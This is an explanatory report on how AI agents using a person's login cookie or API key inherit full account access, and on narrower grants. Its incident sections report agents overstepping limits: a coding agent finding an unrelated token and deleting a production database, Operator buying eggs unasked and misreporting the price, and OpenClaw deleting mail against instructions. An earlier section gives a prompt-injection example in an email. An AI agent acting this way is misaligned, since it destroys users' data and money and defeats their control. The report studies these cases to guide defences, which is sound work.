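# Full account access for AI agents that use a person's login cookie or API key, and how to grant less

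## How websites and services decide what a request may do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as clicking on a web page or calling an online service, to complete a task for a user. Many of these tasks involve an account for email, a calendar, a code repository or a shop that has the user's card on file. The agent can act there only if the service accepts its requests. Users usually let the agent work with either a browser in which they have logged in or a secret key that the service issued for the account. Both methods are older than agents, and a service generally treats a request made with either one as the account holder's own. An agent asked to unsubscribe from one newsletter can therefore usually empty the whole mailbox as well. There are narrower ways to grant access, and each changes some step in how a service decides whether to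 carry out a request.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

A browser or other program sends a server a request, which names an address and an action, and the server sends back a response. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard for cookies, describes HTTP, the protocol for these messages, as "mostly stateless". HTTP doesn't link one request to the next, so a server that has just displayed someone's inbox has no built-in way to recognise that the next request comes from the same person. Every request must therefore include whatever the server needs to decide what that request may do.

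Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the requester's identity, and authorizing as granting a "principal" access to certain information. A principal is the entity that receives permissions and is accountable for their use. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his own flights. Both agents are authenticated, but the airline might not authorize the reservation agent to print the list, so that a police request for it reaches the right manager.

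On a personal account, the second part of the decision is usually simple. The account has one owner, who may do everything the site offers, so the site only checks whether the requested item, such as a message or an order, belongs to that account.

### From a password to a cookie

Suppose a woman logs in to a webmail site and, an hour later, deletes a message.

1. She types her name and password, and the browser sends them to the server. The server compares the password with its records. She will not have to prove her identity this way again for some time.
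2. The server generates a value that nobody could guess, a session identifier, and records that it belongs to her account. It sends the value to the browser in a header called Set-Cookie. Barth's sample value is `SID=31d4d96e407aad42`.
3. The browser stores this session cookie and adds it to every later request to the site. She does nothing to make this happen and sees no sign of it.
4. She clicks "delete". The request names the message and carries the cookie. The server looks up the identifier, finds her session and her account, confirms that the session has not ended and that the message is hers, and deletes it.

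The identifier is meaningless in itself, which is deliberate. Barth explains that servers commonly keep the session's details on their own side and use the identifier as a key to look them up, so that a thief who reads the cookie learns nothing from its contents. The thief can still use it to deal with the server, though. (The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes these standards, has since approved a revision to replace Barth's text; the notice of approval, the IETF's *Protocol Action*, describes the same two headers for the same purpose.)

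A server can tell the browser which hosts and which parts of a site should receive a cookie, restrict the cookie to encrypted connections, and set an expiry date. Barth suggests that two weeks might be reasonable for a typical session identifier. These settings limit where and for how long the browser sends the cookie, but not which actions the cookie allows. A site can keep a list of permitted actions with the session on its own server, but the cookie standard has no field for a user to request a session that can read mail but not delete it.

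### A call made with a key

Programs that run unattended usually use a service's API (application programming interface), a set of addresses and message formats meant for software, rather than its web pages. Instead of logging in, they send an API key, a long-lived secret that authorizes them to act on an account. The user typically creates the key on a settings page and copies it into the program.

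A call can be as short as three lines, as in a sample from the bearer token part of *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012). The first line, `GET /resource`, asks to read something, and the second names the server. The third is a header called Authorization, which holds the word "Bearer" and then the secret, a string of random-looking characters. Jones and Hardt wrote the format for OAuth tokens (described below), but they note that it works for bearer tokens "from any source", and a service can use it for its API keys. There is no session, so on each call the server looks up the secret, finds the account behind it, confirms that nobody has revoked it, and checks which permissions the service has recorded for it before acting.

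When a server refuses a request, the status code shows which part of the decision failed. If the secret is missing, expired or revoked, the server returns 401. If the secret is valid but doesn't grant enough privilege for the request, the server returns 403. (Code 401 is misleadingly labeled "Unauthorized", although it means that authentication failed.) A program whose key carries every permission on the account will seldom get a 403, so little will stop it from doing more than its user intended.

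### Bearer credentials and OAuth

Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder. API keys and session cookies both fit this definition, so an agent that holds one can do anything with it that the user can. Barth warns that even if a server encrypts and signs a cookie's contents, an attacker can still transplant the cookie into another browser or replay it later. A proof-of-possession credential instead requires the holder to show that it also has a particular cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless without the key.

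Bearer credentials make it very easy to put an agent to work. The user pastes a key into a settings file, or opens a browser that already holds the cookie, and the service accepts the agent's requests even if it has no record of the agent. The credential identifies an account but doesn't show whether a person or a program sent the request. A site may guess from other signs, such as the speed of the clicks, but the request has already passed the credential check.

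OAuth is the usual way to let a program act on an account without giving it the password. Before OAuth, a program that wanted someone's data asked for her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the core text of the standard, lists the problems with this: the program has to store the password, it gains far broader access than it needs, and she can shut it out only by changing the password, which shuts out every other program too. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs photos from a photo-sharing site. The printing service sends the user to an authorization server that the photo site trusts. She logs in there, so the printing service never sees her password, and approves the request. The authorization server sends her browser back with a code, which the printing service exchanges for an access token. It presents that token whenever it fetches a photo. The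 token has a specific lifetime and specific scopes, which are named permissions, such as reading mail. But it is commonly a bearer token, so a thief who copies it can use it until it expires or the service revokes it.

### How an agent reaches an account

One way for an agent to act on a user's account is through a browser. The agent's software shows the model the current page as a screenshot or text, the model chooses the next step, such as clicking a button, and the software performs it in the browser. If the user has logged in there, the browser already has the session cookie and sends it with the agent's requests just as it would with the user's own. The model never needs to see the cookie. This approach is attractive because it works on any site with a login page, without the site's cooperation.

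The other route is through tools. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a purpose and the inputs it requires. When the model outputs a tool's name and inputs, the surrounding program adds the key or token and makes the API call. Here too, the credential normally stays in the program, outside the text that the model reads and writes.

Developers used to build each such connection separately. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented a common standard, now generally known as MCP. A developer makes a service available through an MCP server, and the AI application contains an MCP client that connects to it. For example, the Model Context Protocol project's introduction describes agents that can access a user's Google Calendar and Notion, a note-taking service. Users may never see the term "MCP", because Anthropic calls the MCP servers they add to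 Claude, its assistant, "connectors".

A tool call over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a short message. In the sample published with the protocol's July 2026 version, the method is `tools/call`, the tool is `search`, and the only argument is the word "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That version also removed the opening handshake and the protocol's own sessions, so each request now identifies the client on its own. The MCP server usually calls another service in turn, such as the calendar service that holds the data. A post on the release candidate describes how developers can trace one call from the host application through the client and the MCP server to whatever the server calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

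Credentials therefore need to be checked in two places. The first is between the client and the MCP server, where the Model Context Protocol's specification, *Authorization* (2026), makes authorization optional. When developers implement it over HTTP, the specification builds on OAuth. The client must send its token with every request, and the server must confirm that the token was meant for it and must not accept or pass on any other token. An MCP server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges messages directly with the client should instead take its credentials "from the environment", meaning from values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. These values are likely to include an API key.

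The second check happens at the service behind the MCP server. An MCP server may not forward the client's token, so it needs a separate credential for that service, and the service checks that credential. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that a typical deployment involves more than a user and an application, and that its authorization relationships may cross the boundaries of several organizations. This can make it hard to say who is making a request. For example, a calendar service receives a valid credential from an MCP server, but the decision to delete an appointment came from a model inside another company's application, acting for a person who may have asked for something else.

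### Least privilege, ambient authority and prompt injection

Under the principle of least privilege, a program or user should hold "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job," as Saltzer and Schroeder put it. Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can cause. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder offered this and their other design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs a closer look but is not automatically wrong. The current Model Context Protocol specification recommends but does not require that clients request only the scopes they need for what they intend to do.

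A program uses ambient authority when it names only an object and an action, and the permission comes from its surroundings. For example, when an ordinary desktop program opens a file, it supplies the file's name, and the operating system checks the rights of the user who started the program. Cookies work the same way on the web. Barth describes them as separating designation from authorization, since the address in the request identifies what to act on, while the cookie, which the browser adds automatically, gives permission to act. Anyone who can choose the address can then use that permission. Barth notes that this weakness has several names, including the confused deputy, meaning a program that someone leads into using one party's authority for another party's purpose.

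The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable ticket that both names one object and proves the right to use it. Barth suggests that sites could treat web addresses as capabilities by putting a secret in the address, as a link that opens a single shared document does, but does not present this as a complete solution. Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses because servers are very likely to log the address, including the secret.

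Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that causes the agent to follow someone else's instructions. It is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page or email as parts of one input, with no reliable boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read. For example, an email that looks like an invoice might contain a line telling any AI assistant to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. If an agent sorting the mailbox follows that line, the mail server accepts the request because it carries a genuine session cookie and the account owner is allowed to forward mail.

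## What an agent inherits with a cookie or a key

An agent that can forward one bank statement can usually delete the whole mailbox too. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives exact terms for comparing a task with the access behind it. A grant F is a set of permissions, and each permission s allows a set of operations, M(s). The authority footprint of the grant is everything that at least one of its permissions allows:

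A(F) = M(s₁) ∪ M(s₂) ∪ … ∪ M(sₙ)

A task T is also a set of operations. The grant is sufficient when the footprint contains every operation the task needs (T ⊆ A(F)). The rest of the footprint, A(F) − T, is excess authority, the operations that the agent can carry out but doesn't need. Xu wrote the definition for named permissions such as OAuth scopes, but a login can be treated as a grant with one very large permission, "act as the account owner".

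### A shop account with 40 operations

A hypothetical shop account has 40 operations, of which 18 read something and 22 change something. An operation is one kind of request, so "place an order" counts once, whatever the item or price. The user tells her agent, "Send me last month's invoices." The agent needs two reads for this, one to list the orders between two dates and one to download an invoice. It has her login cookie, so A(F) contains all 40 operations. The excess is 38, made up of 16 reads and all 22 changes.

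| Possible harm | Excess operations | Examples | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 5 | Erase a saved list, close the account | Only if the shop keeps a copy and agrees to restore it |
| Purchase | 5 | Place an order, start a subscription, buy a gift card | Often, by cancelling or returning; not once someone has spent the gift card |
| Settings | 10 | Change the delivery address, email address or password | Usually, if she notices and can still log in |
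| Disclosure | 18 | Read saved addresses, publish a wish list | No |

The last row combines the 16 unneeded reads with publishing a wish list and writing to a seller, the two operations that send information out. A read alone does limited harm because the details reach only the agent and the company that runs its model. Either of these operations would let the agent leak those details to others.

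The count of 38 understates the excess access, because even the two read operations the task needs expose years of purchases when the user asked for only one month. "Download an invoice," for example, works for any invoice.

A count is also only one way to measure a grant. Xu scores grants by number of operations, number of changes they allow, services reached and administrative powers, and these measures can rank two grants differently. Blocking an operation also doesn't help if another one has the same result. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared two modes of OpenCode, a coding agent, against a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file or reading stored credentials. One mode blocks the main agent's file-editing tool but leaves it the command line, and it could still bring about 537 of the outcomes, the same ones as the unrestricted mode. In the shop, blocking "read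 saved addresses" would achieve little if every invoice shows the address.

### Comparing a browser login with an API key

A browser agent often gets access to far more than one account, because the browser session covers every site where the user has signed in (*The Agent Clicks Approve*, 2026). *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities* (Krause, Suray and colleagues, 2025), which covers password changes on large websites, reports that most people have tens or even hundreds of online accounts. An agent using an everyday browser profile may therefore reach dozens of accounts, including those for a shop, a bank and an employer's systems. *Mind the Web* (2025), a security analysis of browser agents, reports that an agent installed as a browser extension can also use autofill to log in to other sites.

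An agent that can read a person's mailbox could also use password-reset emails to get into accounts for which the browser holds no cookie. Krause and colleagues opened accounts on 111 highly ranked sites and studied how each one handles a forgotten password. The sites commonly handled resets by email, and some of the emailed links logged the user in immediately.

The user can reduce the number of accounts an agent can reach without help from any site. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends a separate browser profile with only the accounts the task requires. It warns that an incognito window doesn't isolate accounts if the extension and the login state are still available. The agent still has full access to each account in a separate profile, so the shop's 38 unneeded operations remain available to it.

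An API key usually works at only one service, but it tends to last much longer than a cookie. Access keys at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, do not expire. An API key also sits in a settings file, where other programs on the machine may be able to read it. What the key can do depends on the permissions of the user it belongs to. A key for the root user, AWS's name for the account's owner, gives full access to every service and resource in the account, including billing information. AWS strongly recommends against creating one.

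In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) measured how long leaked keys stay exposed and how much access some of them give. They searched about 10 million websites for credentials to 14 services, tested the candidates with harmless calls, and found 1,748 that worked. Earlier copies of the pages showed that the keys had been public for 12 months on average and for 60 months in the longest case.

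The exposed credentials included 119 tokens for GitHub, a site that hosts code. Together they opened 9,720 repositories, or code projects, 4,270 of them private. The tokens allowed changes to the code in all of these repositories and gave administrator rights over 7,942. Some tokens opened no repository, while one opened 3,496. An owner can be badly wrong about what a key allows. A developer whose firmware runs in drones and toys told the researchers that the exposed credentials could only read public projects, then checked and found that they had full access. Websites published these keys by accident, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often an agent's key leaks or does damage.

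GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) that 64% of the valid secrets found in 2022 still worked four years later. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that an earlier GitGuardian count is a vendor's measurement, not a census, because it depends on what the detectors cover and how the company defines a secret.

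### Actions that need a fresh password

A site can reduce what a cookie allows by asking for fresh proof of identity before certain actions. GitHub's *Sudo mode* documentation describes a system in which a signed-in user must authenticate again, for example with a password, passkey or second factor, before deleting the account, changing its email address, creating an access token, authorizing an outside application or adding an SSH key (a credential that lets another machine reach the user's code). GitHub considers actions like these sensitive because each "could allow a new person or system to access your account". Ordinary work such as editing a file needs only the cookie. If the invented shop required fresh proof of identity for closing the account and changing the password or email address, the excess would fall from 38 operations to 35.

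Most actions have no such guard because each prompt interrupts the user. When GitHub (2013) introduced sudo mode, it wanted confirmation for dangerous actions without making people constantly enter their passwords. A guard can also exist but go unused. Maeda, in *Enable sudo mode by default*, pointed out that Redmine, a project-management program, had sudo mode but shipped with it turned off and left it out of the administration screens, so administrators were unlikely to discover it. (The project has since marked his request as fixed.) Maeda describes the purpose as limiting the damage from hijacked or unattended sessions, which doesn't include a session that the owner has deliberately handed to an agent.

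These safeguards also have gaps. After a user confirms one sensitive action at GitHub, further ones need no confirmation for two hours, and each one restarts the two-hour period. If the user hands the browser to an agent during that time, the agent can take sensitive actions without confirmation too. Of the 96 sites that offered a password change in the study by Krause and colleagues, 16 didn't ask for the current password. A password prompt may not stop an agent if the browser fills in the password. A code sent by email, which GitHub uses for people who log in through another company's account, won't stop an agent that can read the mailbox.

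With an API key, usually nobody is present to answer a prompt, so the service has to rely on the permissions it has recorded for the key.

### Logs, revocation and access that outlasts the task

If a user and an agent share a cookie, a shop's log shows the same account and session for both. If an unwanted order arrives, the user can't prove from the log that the agent placed it, and the shop can't search for the agent's other actions. *Mind the Web* proposes marking actions that an agent performed, and giving each agent its own identity would also help. An API key that the user creates for only one agent makes that agent's calls easier to identify, if the service logs which key made each call.

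Sharing also makes it harder to cut the agent off. If the agent works in the user's own browser, logging it out of the shop logs the user out too. Changing the password may not end the session. Krause and colleagues found that only 8 of the 96 sites logged the user out on all devices after a password change.

Revoking a key stops every program that uses it. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the exposed keys and then checked the keys daily. After two weeks, the number still visible on the websites had fallen by 50%, but the number that still worked had fallen by only about 26%. The researchers suggest that some owners thought removing a key from the website was enough, that some keys were harmless or out of use, and that some websites used one key for several purposes and couldn't easily replace it. GitGuardian likewise says that leaked secrets stay valid for a long time because teams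 fear that replacing them will cause production outages.

Some of the operations an agent inherits create access that continues after the agent has finished. An SSH key added to a GitHub account doesn't depend on the browser session. One click on a consent page can give an outside application its own token, and *The Agent Clicks Approve* examines agents that approve access that wasn't mentioned in the task. A mail rule that forwards every message to another address needs no further login. Logging the agent out or letting its cookie expire removes none of these, so the user also has to check the account's settings for new keys, applications and rules.

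### Binding a credential to a device or key

Much recent work on cookies and tokens aims to stop theft. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a proposed web standard, ties a login to the machine where it took place. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, and W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), the draft standard, describe how it works:

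1. When the user logs in, the browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys. On Windows, Chrome uses the computer's security chip, so the private key can't leave the machine.
2. The site records the public key and issues a cookie with a short life.
3. When that cookie has expired, the browser holds back the next request, proves to the site that it still has the private key, and receives a new cookie.
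4. The request then goes ahead with an ordinary cookie.

If a thief copies the cookie to another computer, it soon expires. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for sessions that DBSC protects, but they give no figure. In May 2026 the feature became generally available in Chrome on Windows and on by default for users of Google's business accounts, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Helme, in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, describes two deployment faults that turned bound sessions back into ordinary bearer sessions while everything appeared to work.

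None of this changes what an agent in the user's own browser can do. The W3C draft lists preventing temporary access by an attacker on the device as a non-goal, because any program running there as the user can probably still get requests signed. The draft's "session scope" lists the web addresses a session covers but not the actions it permits, so the shop cookie allows the same 40 operations with or without DBSC.

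In *RFC 9449*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues describe Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which does a similar job for OAuth tokens. The client program attaches a freshly signed proof to every request. The proof covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token, and the server checks that it was signed with the key the token is bound to. Fett and colleagues state that a valid proof alone is not enough to decide whether to allow access, and they treat attacks by code running inside the client as out of scope. When an agent uses DPoP, the client is the agent's own program, which signs mistaken requests as well as correct ones. The basic proof also doesn't cover the request body, which often contains an amount or a recipient.

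Binding can still affect where an agent runs. Cookies copied from the user's computer to an agent on a company's servers would soon stop working, so she would have to log in again on those servers or run the agent on her own machine. Either way, the agent would have full access to the account.

### The case for full access

An agent can use a person's login without any work from the site, but the site has to define a narrower permission, enforce it and offer it to users. Sites are slow to adopt even much simpler aids for outside programs. In 2018 an Apple engineer proposed a fixed web address that would forward visitors to a site's password-change page, and the W3C published a draft in 2021. Krause and colleagues found the address on 6 of 111 sites, and it led straight to the change form on only one of them.

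Building a special tool for each site isn't easy either. The password manager Dashlane launched one-click password changes in 2014, rebuilt the feature in 2021 and dropped it in 2022 because it tended to break when sites changed their forms. An agent with a login can look at the changed page and try to work out what to do.

Isolation also makes an agent less useful. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, could bring about 552 of their 599 outcomes in its default mode but only 76 in its planning mode, which removes the command line. These figures count what a coding agent could do, not tasks it finished, so they are only a rough guide to how much less useful an isolated agent would be to someone with a mailbox and a shop account. But ordinary errands do involve several accounts. To find a free evening, book a table and tell a friend, an agent needs a calendar, a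 restaurant's website and a mailbox, and it couldn't finish the job in a browser profile with only one of them.

An agent can sometimes stay useful without sole control. Chen and colleagues found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could bring about 599 outcomes in its Full Access mode and 597 in the mode that asks for approval. The main difference was that 279 of the outcomes in the approval mode also needed the user's consent, so full access mostly saved the user interruptions.

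The agent would handle the invoice request just as well without access to the 38 shop operations it doesn't need. The user would notice the narrower grant only later, when she asked the agent to return a kettle and had to give it more access first.

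## How an agent's own mistakes become deletions, purchases and changed settings

An agent with more access than it needs can do damage even without an attacker. It may misread a page, lose an instruction or take a step that nobody asked for.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

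1. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which developers use for testing. It ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
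3. It looked for a credential that would allow this and found a Railway API token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services.
4. It sent Railway's API a single request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's server deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database.
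5. The volume's backups appeared to go with it. The newest copy that PocketOS could still recover was three months old.

According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

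Railway agrees about the request itself. In the company blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the call like one from any deployment script.

### Two accounts of the token

Crane writes that Railway did not warn that a token for domain changes could also delete production volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. He calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power, and says nobody can restrict one by operation, environment or resource.

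Abdelwahab lists four types of access, from broadest to narrowest:

- An account token reaches everything in the account, across all of its workspaces.
- A workspace token reaches one workspace, and suits a team's automated deployments.
- A project token reaches one project, and its creator can restrict it to one environment, such as staging.
- OAuth gives an outside application only the permissions that the user has explicitly granted.

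The PocketOS token was an account token. Abdelwahab says the right scope existed, but he concedes that token creation "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

Crane was therefore wrong that Railway had no way to restrict a token to one environment, although Railway accepts his complaint about how it presented the choice. His complaint that tokens can't be limited to particular operations still holds, at least for ordinary tokens. According to Abdelwahab, account, workspace and project tokens give access to different projects but allow the same operations in them. Only OAuth has finer permissions, and Railway designed it for outside applications.

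A token restricted to staging couldn't have deleted a production volume, but it also couldn't have changed the domains of live services. If Crane needed the token for live services, even the narrowest suitable project token would have covered production and could presumably have deleted the volume.

### How the data came back

When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, for ABC News, that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes.

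The 30 hours ran from the deletion to Crane's post, and the 30 minutes from his direct contact with Cooper to the recovery. PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days in all. Crane later said Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out", but Crane's original post quotes Cooper's reply to his first public message, so it isn't clear why the direct contact took so long.

The accounts of the backups also differ. Crane believed they were gone because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the API call made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't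 fully recover the data from recent months, which fits Crane's first post but not what he and Railway said later. The lasting harm was therefore the disruption and the manual work, but PocketOS couldn't have known that while its customers were waiting.

### Which change would have prevented the loss?

Four things had to go wrong together, and one was the agent's mistaken belief about the environment. When Crane asked it to explain the deletion, the agent said it had guessed that only staging would be affected and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model composes such an explanation after the event, so it isn't reliable evidence of what led to the action, but this one is consistent with the rest of Crane's account.

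The agent also went well beyond its task. Nobody had asked it to search for another credential or to delete a volume, even one that held only test data. Crane says written rules from both Cursor and PocketOS should have prevented this. But the rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive git commands, which change the stored history of a code project, unless the user requests them. A call to delete a volume isn't a git command, so the rule's wording doesn't cover it, though its purpose clearly does.

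The remaining causes were at Railway. The token gave access to the whole account, and the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, and the company has since added the same delay to the API.

| Change | Would it have saved the data? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checks which environment uses the volume | Probably | The model makes the check and acts on the answer |
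| The agent stops at the mismatch and asks | Yes | The model follows its instructions |
| The token works only in staging | Yes | Crane doesn't need it for live domains |
| The token allows only domain changes | Yes | Railway offers such a token |
| The API delays deletion by 48 hours | Yes | Someone notices in time |

Any one of these changes would probably have been enough. Relying on the agent is the weakest option, because PocketOS already had written rules and they failed. A token limited to domain changes is the strongest, because Railway's server would have rejected the request regardless of the agent's reasoning, without anyone having to notice the mistake. Delaying deletions helps in more situations, including when a person deletes the wrong volume with a suitable token. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so he would have had plenty of time to stop the deletion. But a delay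 doesn't protect against harmful requests other than deletions.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own MCP server, where users choose which projects an agent can reach and no token is stored on the disk. He claims that its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but an agent can still choose the wrong tool. At PocketOS, the agent called the API directly, so the server wouldn't have helped as long as the agent could read the file containing the account token.

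### An unrequested purchase

An agent with a browser login can turn a request for information into a purchase. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes a test of Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked in its own browser. The columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and it bought the eggs. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, dates the purchase to 7 February 2025.

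The credentials were Fowler's logged-in sessions at grocery delivery sites. Operator paused so he could type his passwords himself, and OpenAI's software didn't record them. Once he had logged in, though, the agent could also use the credit cards saved on those sites, which hadn't occurred to him.

Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, service charges, a priority fee, a tip and a bag fee brought the total to $31.43, though Operator reported $19.68.

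OpenAI had a safeguard against this. Its launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, said that Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as submitting an order. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The approval step depended on the agent's own software, and Instacart had no reason to refuse an order from a logged-in customer with a saved card. Removing the card from the account would probably have prevented the purchase and still let Operator compare prices.

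Operator was a preview product, and its successors may skip the permission request less often. They still rely on the same kind of safeguard. According to AARP, OpenAI says ChatGPT will ask permission before actions such as purchases.

Another of Fowler's tests shows how a misreading could change a setting. He logged Operator in to his account with Comcast, his internet provider, and asked it to look for a cheaper plan. Operator reported a plan for $13 a month, but it had missed a minus sign. The page offered a plan for $13 less than the $68 he was paying. Fowler had asked only for information, so he could check the page before changing plans. If he had told Operator to switch him to the cheapest plan, it could have used the same login to act on its error and commit him to a new contract.

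### A mailbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting messages in bulk anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

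Yue attributed the failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, the agent's software replaces older text with a summary. She had tested the setup for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she said her instruction disappeared in the process. She wasn't certain of this diagnosis. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

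The reports differ on how much email she lost. Windows Central writes that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* says that it "deleted and archived" hundreds in Gmail. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails.

Windows Central doesn't report whether OpenClaw used a login, a password or an OAuth token. The credential let the agent delete mail, although the agent only needed to read mail to make suggestions. With a read-only credential, it couldn't have deleted any mail even after losing the instruction.

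Keeping the instruction somewhere other than the conversation could also have helped. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), which proposes checkable promises about what agents do, examines Yue's case. If the agent's software had recorded her consent as structured data and made deletions through a dedicated tool, a checker could have identified each deletion that she hadn't approved. The method works less well when an agent types commands, because a checker can require approval for an exact command but can't work out which files it will delete. After the incident, OpenClaw told Yue that it had saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting, but this rule is also text that a model has to read and follow.

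A coding agent at Replit, a company that hosts software projects, also acted against repeated instructions. It reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. *Holding Agents Accountable* says the agent acted through a database tool but doesn't specify which credential the tool used.

### What incident counts can show

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) includes the Replit deletion among 487 events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. The 487 include demonstrations of what could happen, which the registry separates from events that harmed someone. For example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but the registry counts this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. The registry's project page is on the website of Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products.

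Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products, including Agent Guardian, so it has a commercial reason to find many such cases.

Public reports are a biased sample, even when the people collecting them have no commercial interest. A founder who loses his production database may write about it, but someone whose agent archives the wrong email probably won't. Some companies keep their failures private. Lists of these reports also leave out the tasks that agents completed safely, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from them. The lists are most useful for finding individual cases that others can check.

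### How often agents do more than a request needs

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of how often agents retrieve private data that a request doesn't call for. For example, if a user asks a banking agent for her balance, one tool call is enough, but the agent may also fetch her transaction history and card details.

The test covers eight areas, including banking, healthcare, shopping and email, with six tools in each. It has 240 underlying requests, each in a precise, a moderate and a vague wording, for a total of 720. Two annotators identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy each original request, read literally, and agreed closely before they discussed their differences. The main score is the scope inflation ratio:

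scope inflation ratio = tools the agent called ÷ tools in the smallest sufficient set

A score of 2 means the agent called twice as many tools as it needed. An agent could also get a low score by skipping necessary calls, so Zhang and colleagues separately measured the share of needed tools it called.

Seven models handled every request three times, and all had an average ratio above 1. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest, 1.18, followed by Qwen3.6-Flash at 1.50, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi-K2.7-Code at 1.65, Qwen3.7-Max at 1.74, GLM-5.2 at 1.96 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro at 2.39. On average, the models made about 0.7 unneeded calls per request. DeepSeek-v3 also missed more needed tools than any other model, so it wasn't more careful in any useful sense.

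The wording of the request made the biggest difference. The models called almost exactly the right number of tools for precise requests, but 2.7 times as many as necessary for vague ones, even though the same tools would have satisfied both.

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the costs of two errors. Let θ be the agent's estimate of the probability that a tool is needed, c⁻ the cost of omitting a needed tool and c⁺ the cost of calling an unneeded one. Calling the tool has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c⁺, and omitting it has an expected cost of θc⁻. Calling is cheaper when

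θ > c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻)

If an omission counts as four times as bad as an unneeded call, the agent should call every tool with more than a 20% chance of being needed. When a request is vague, more tools have a moderate chance of being needed, so more of them pass that threshold. The researchers fitted this account to the results afterwards and don't claim that models calculate this way.

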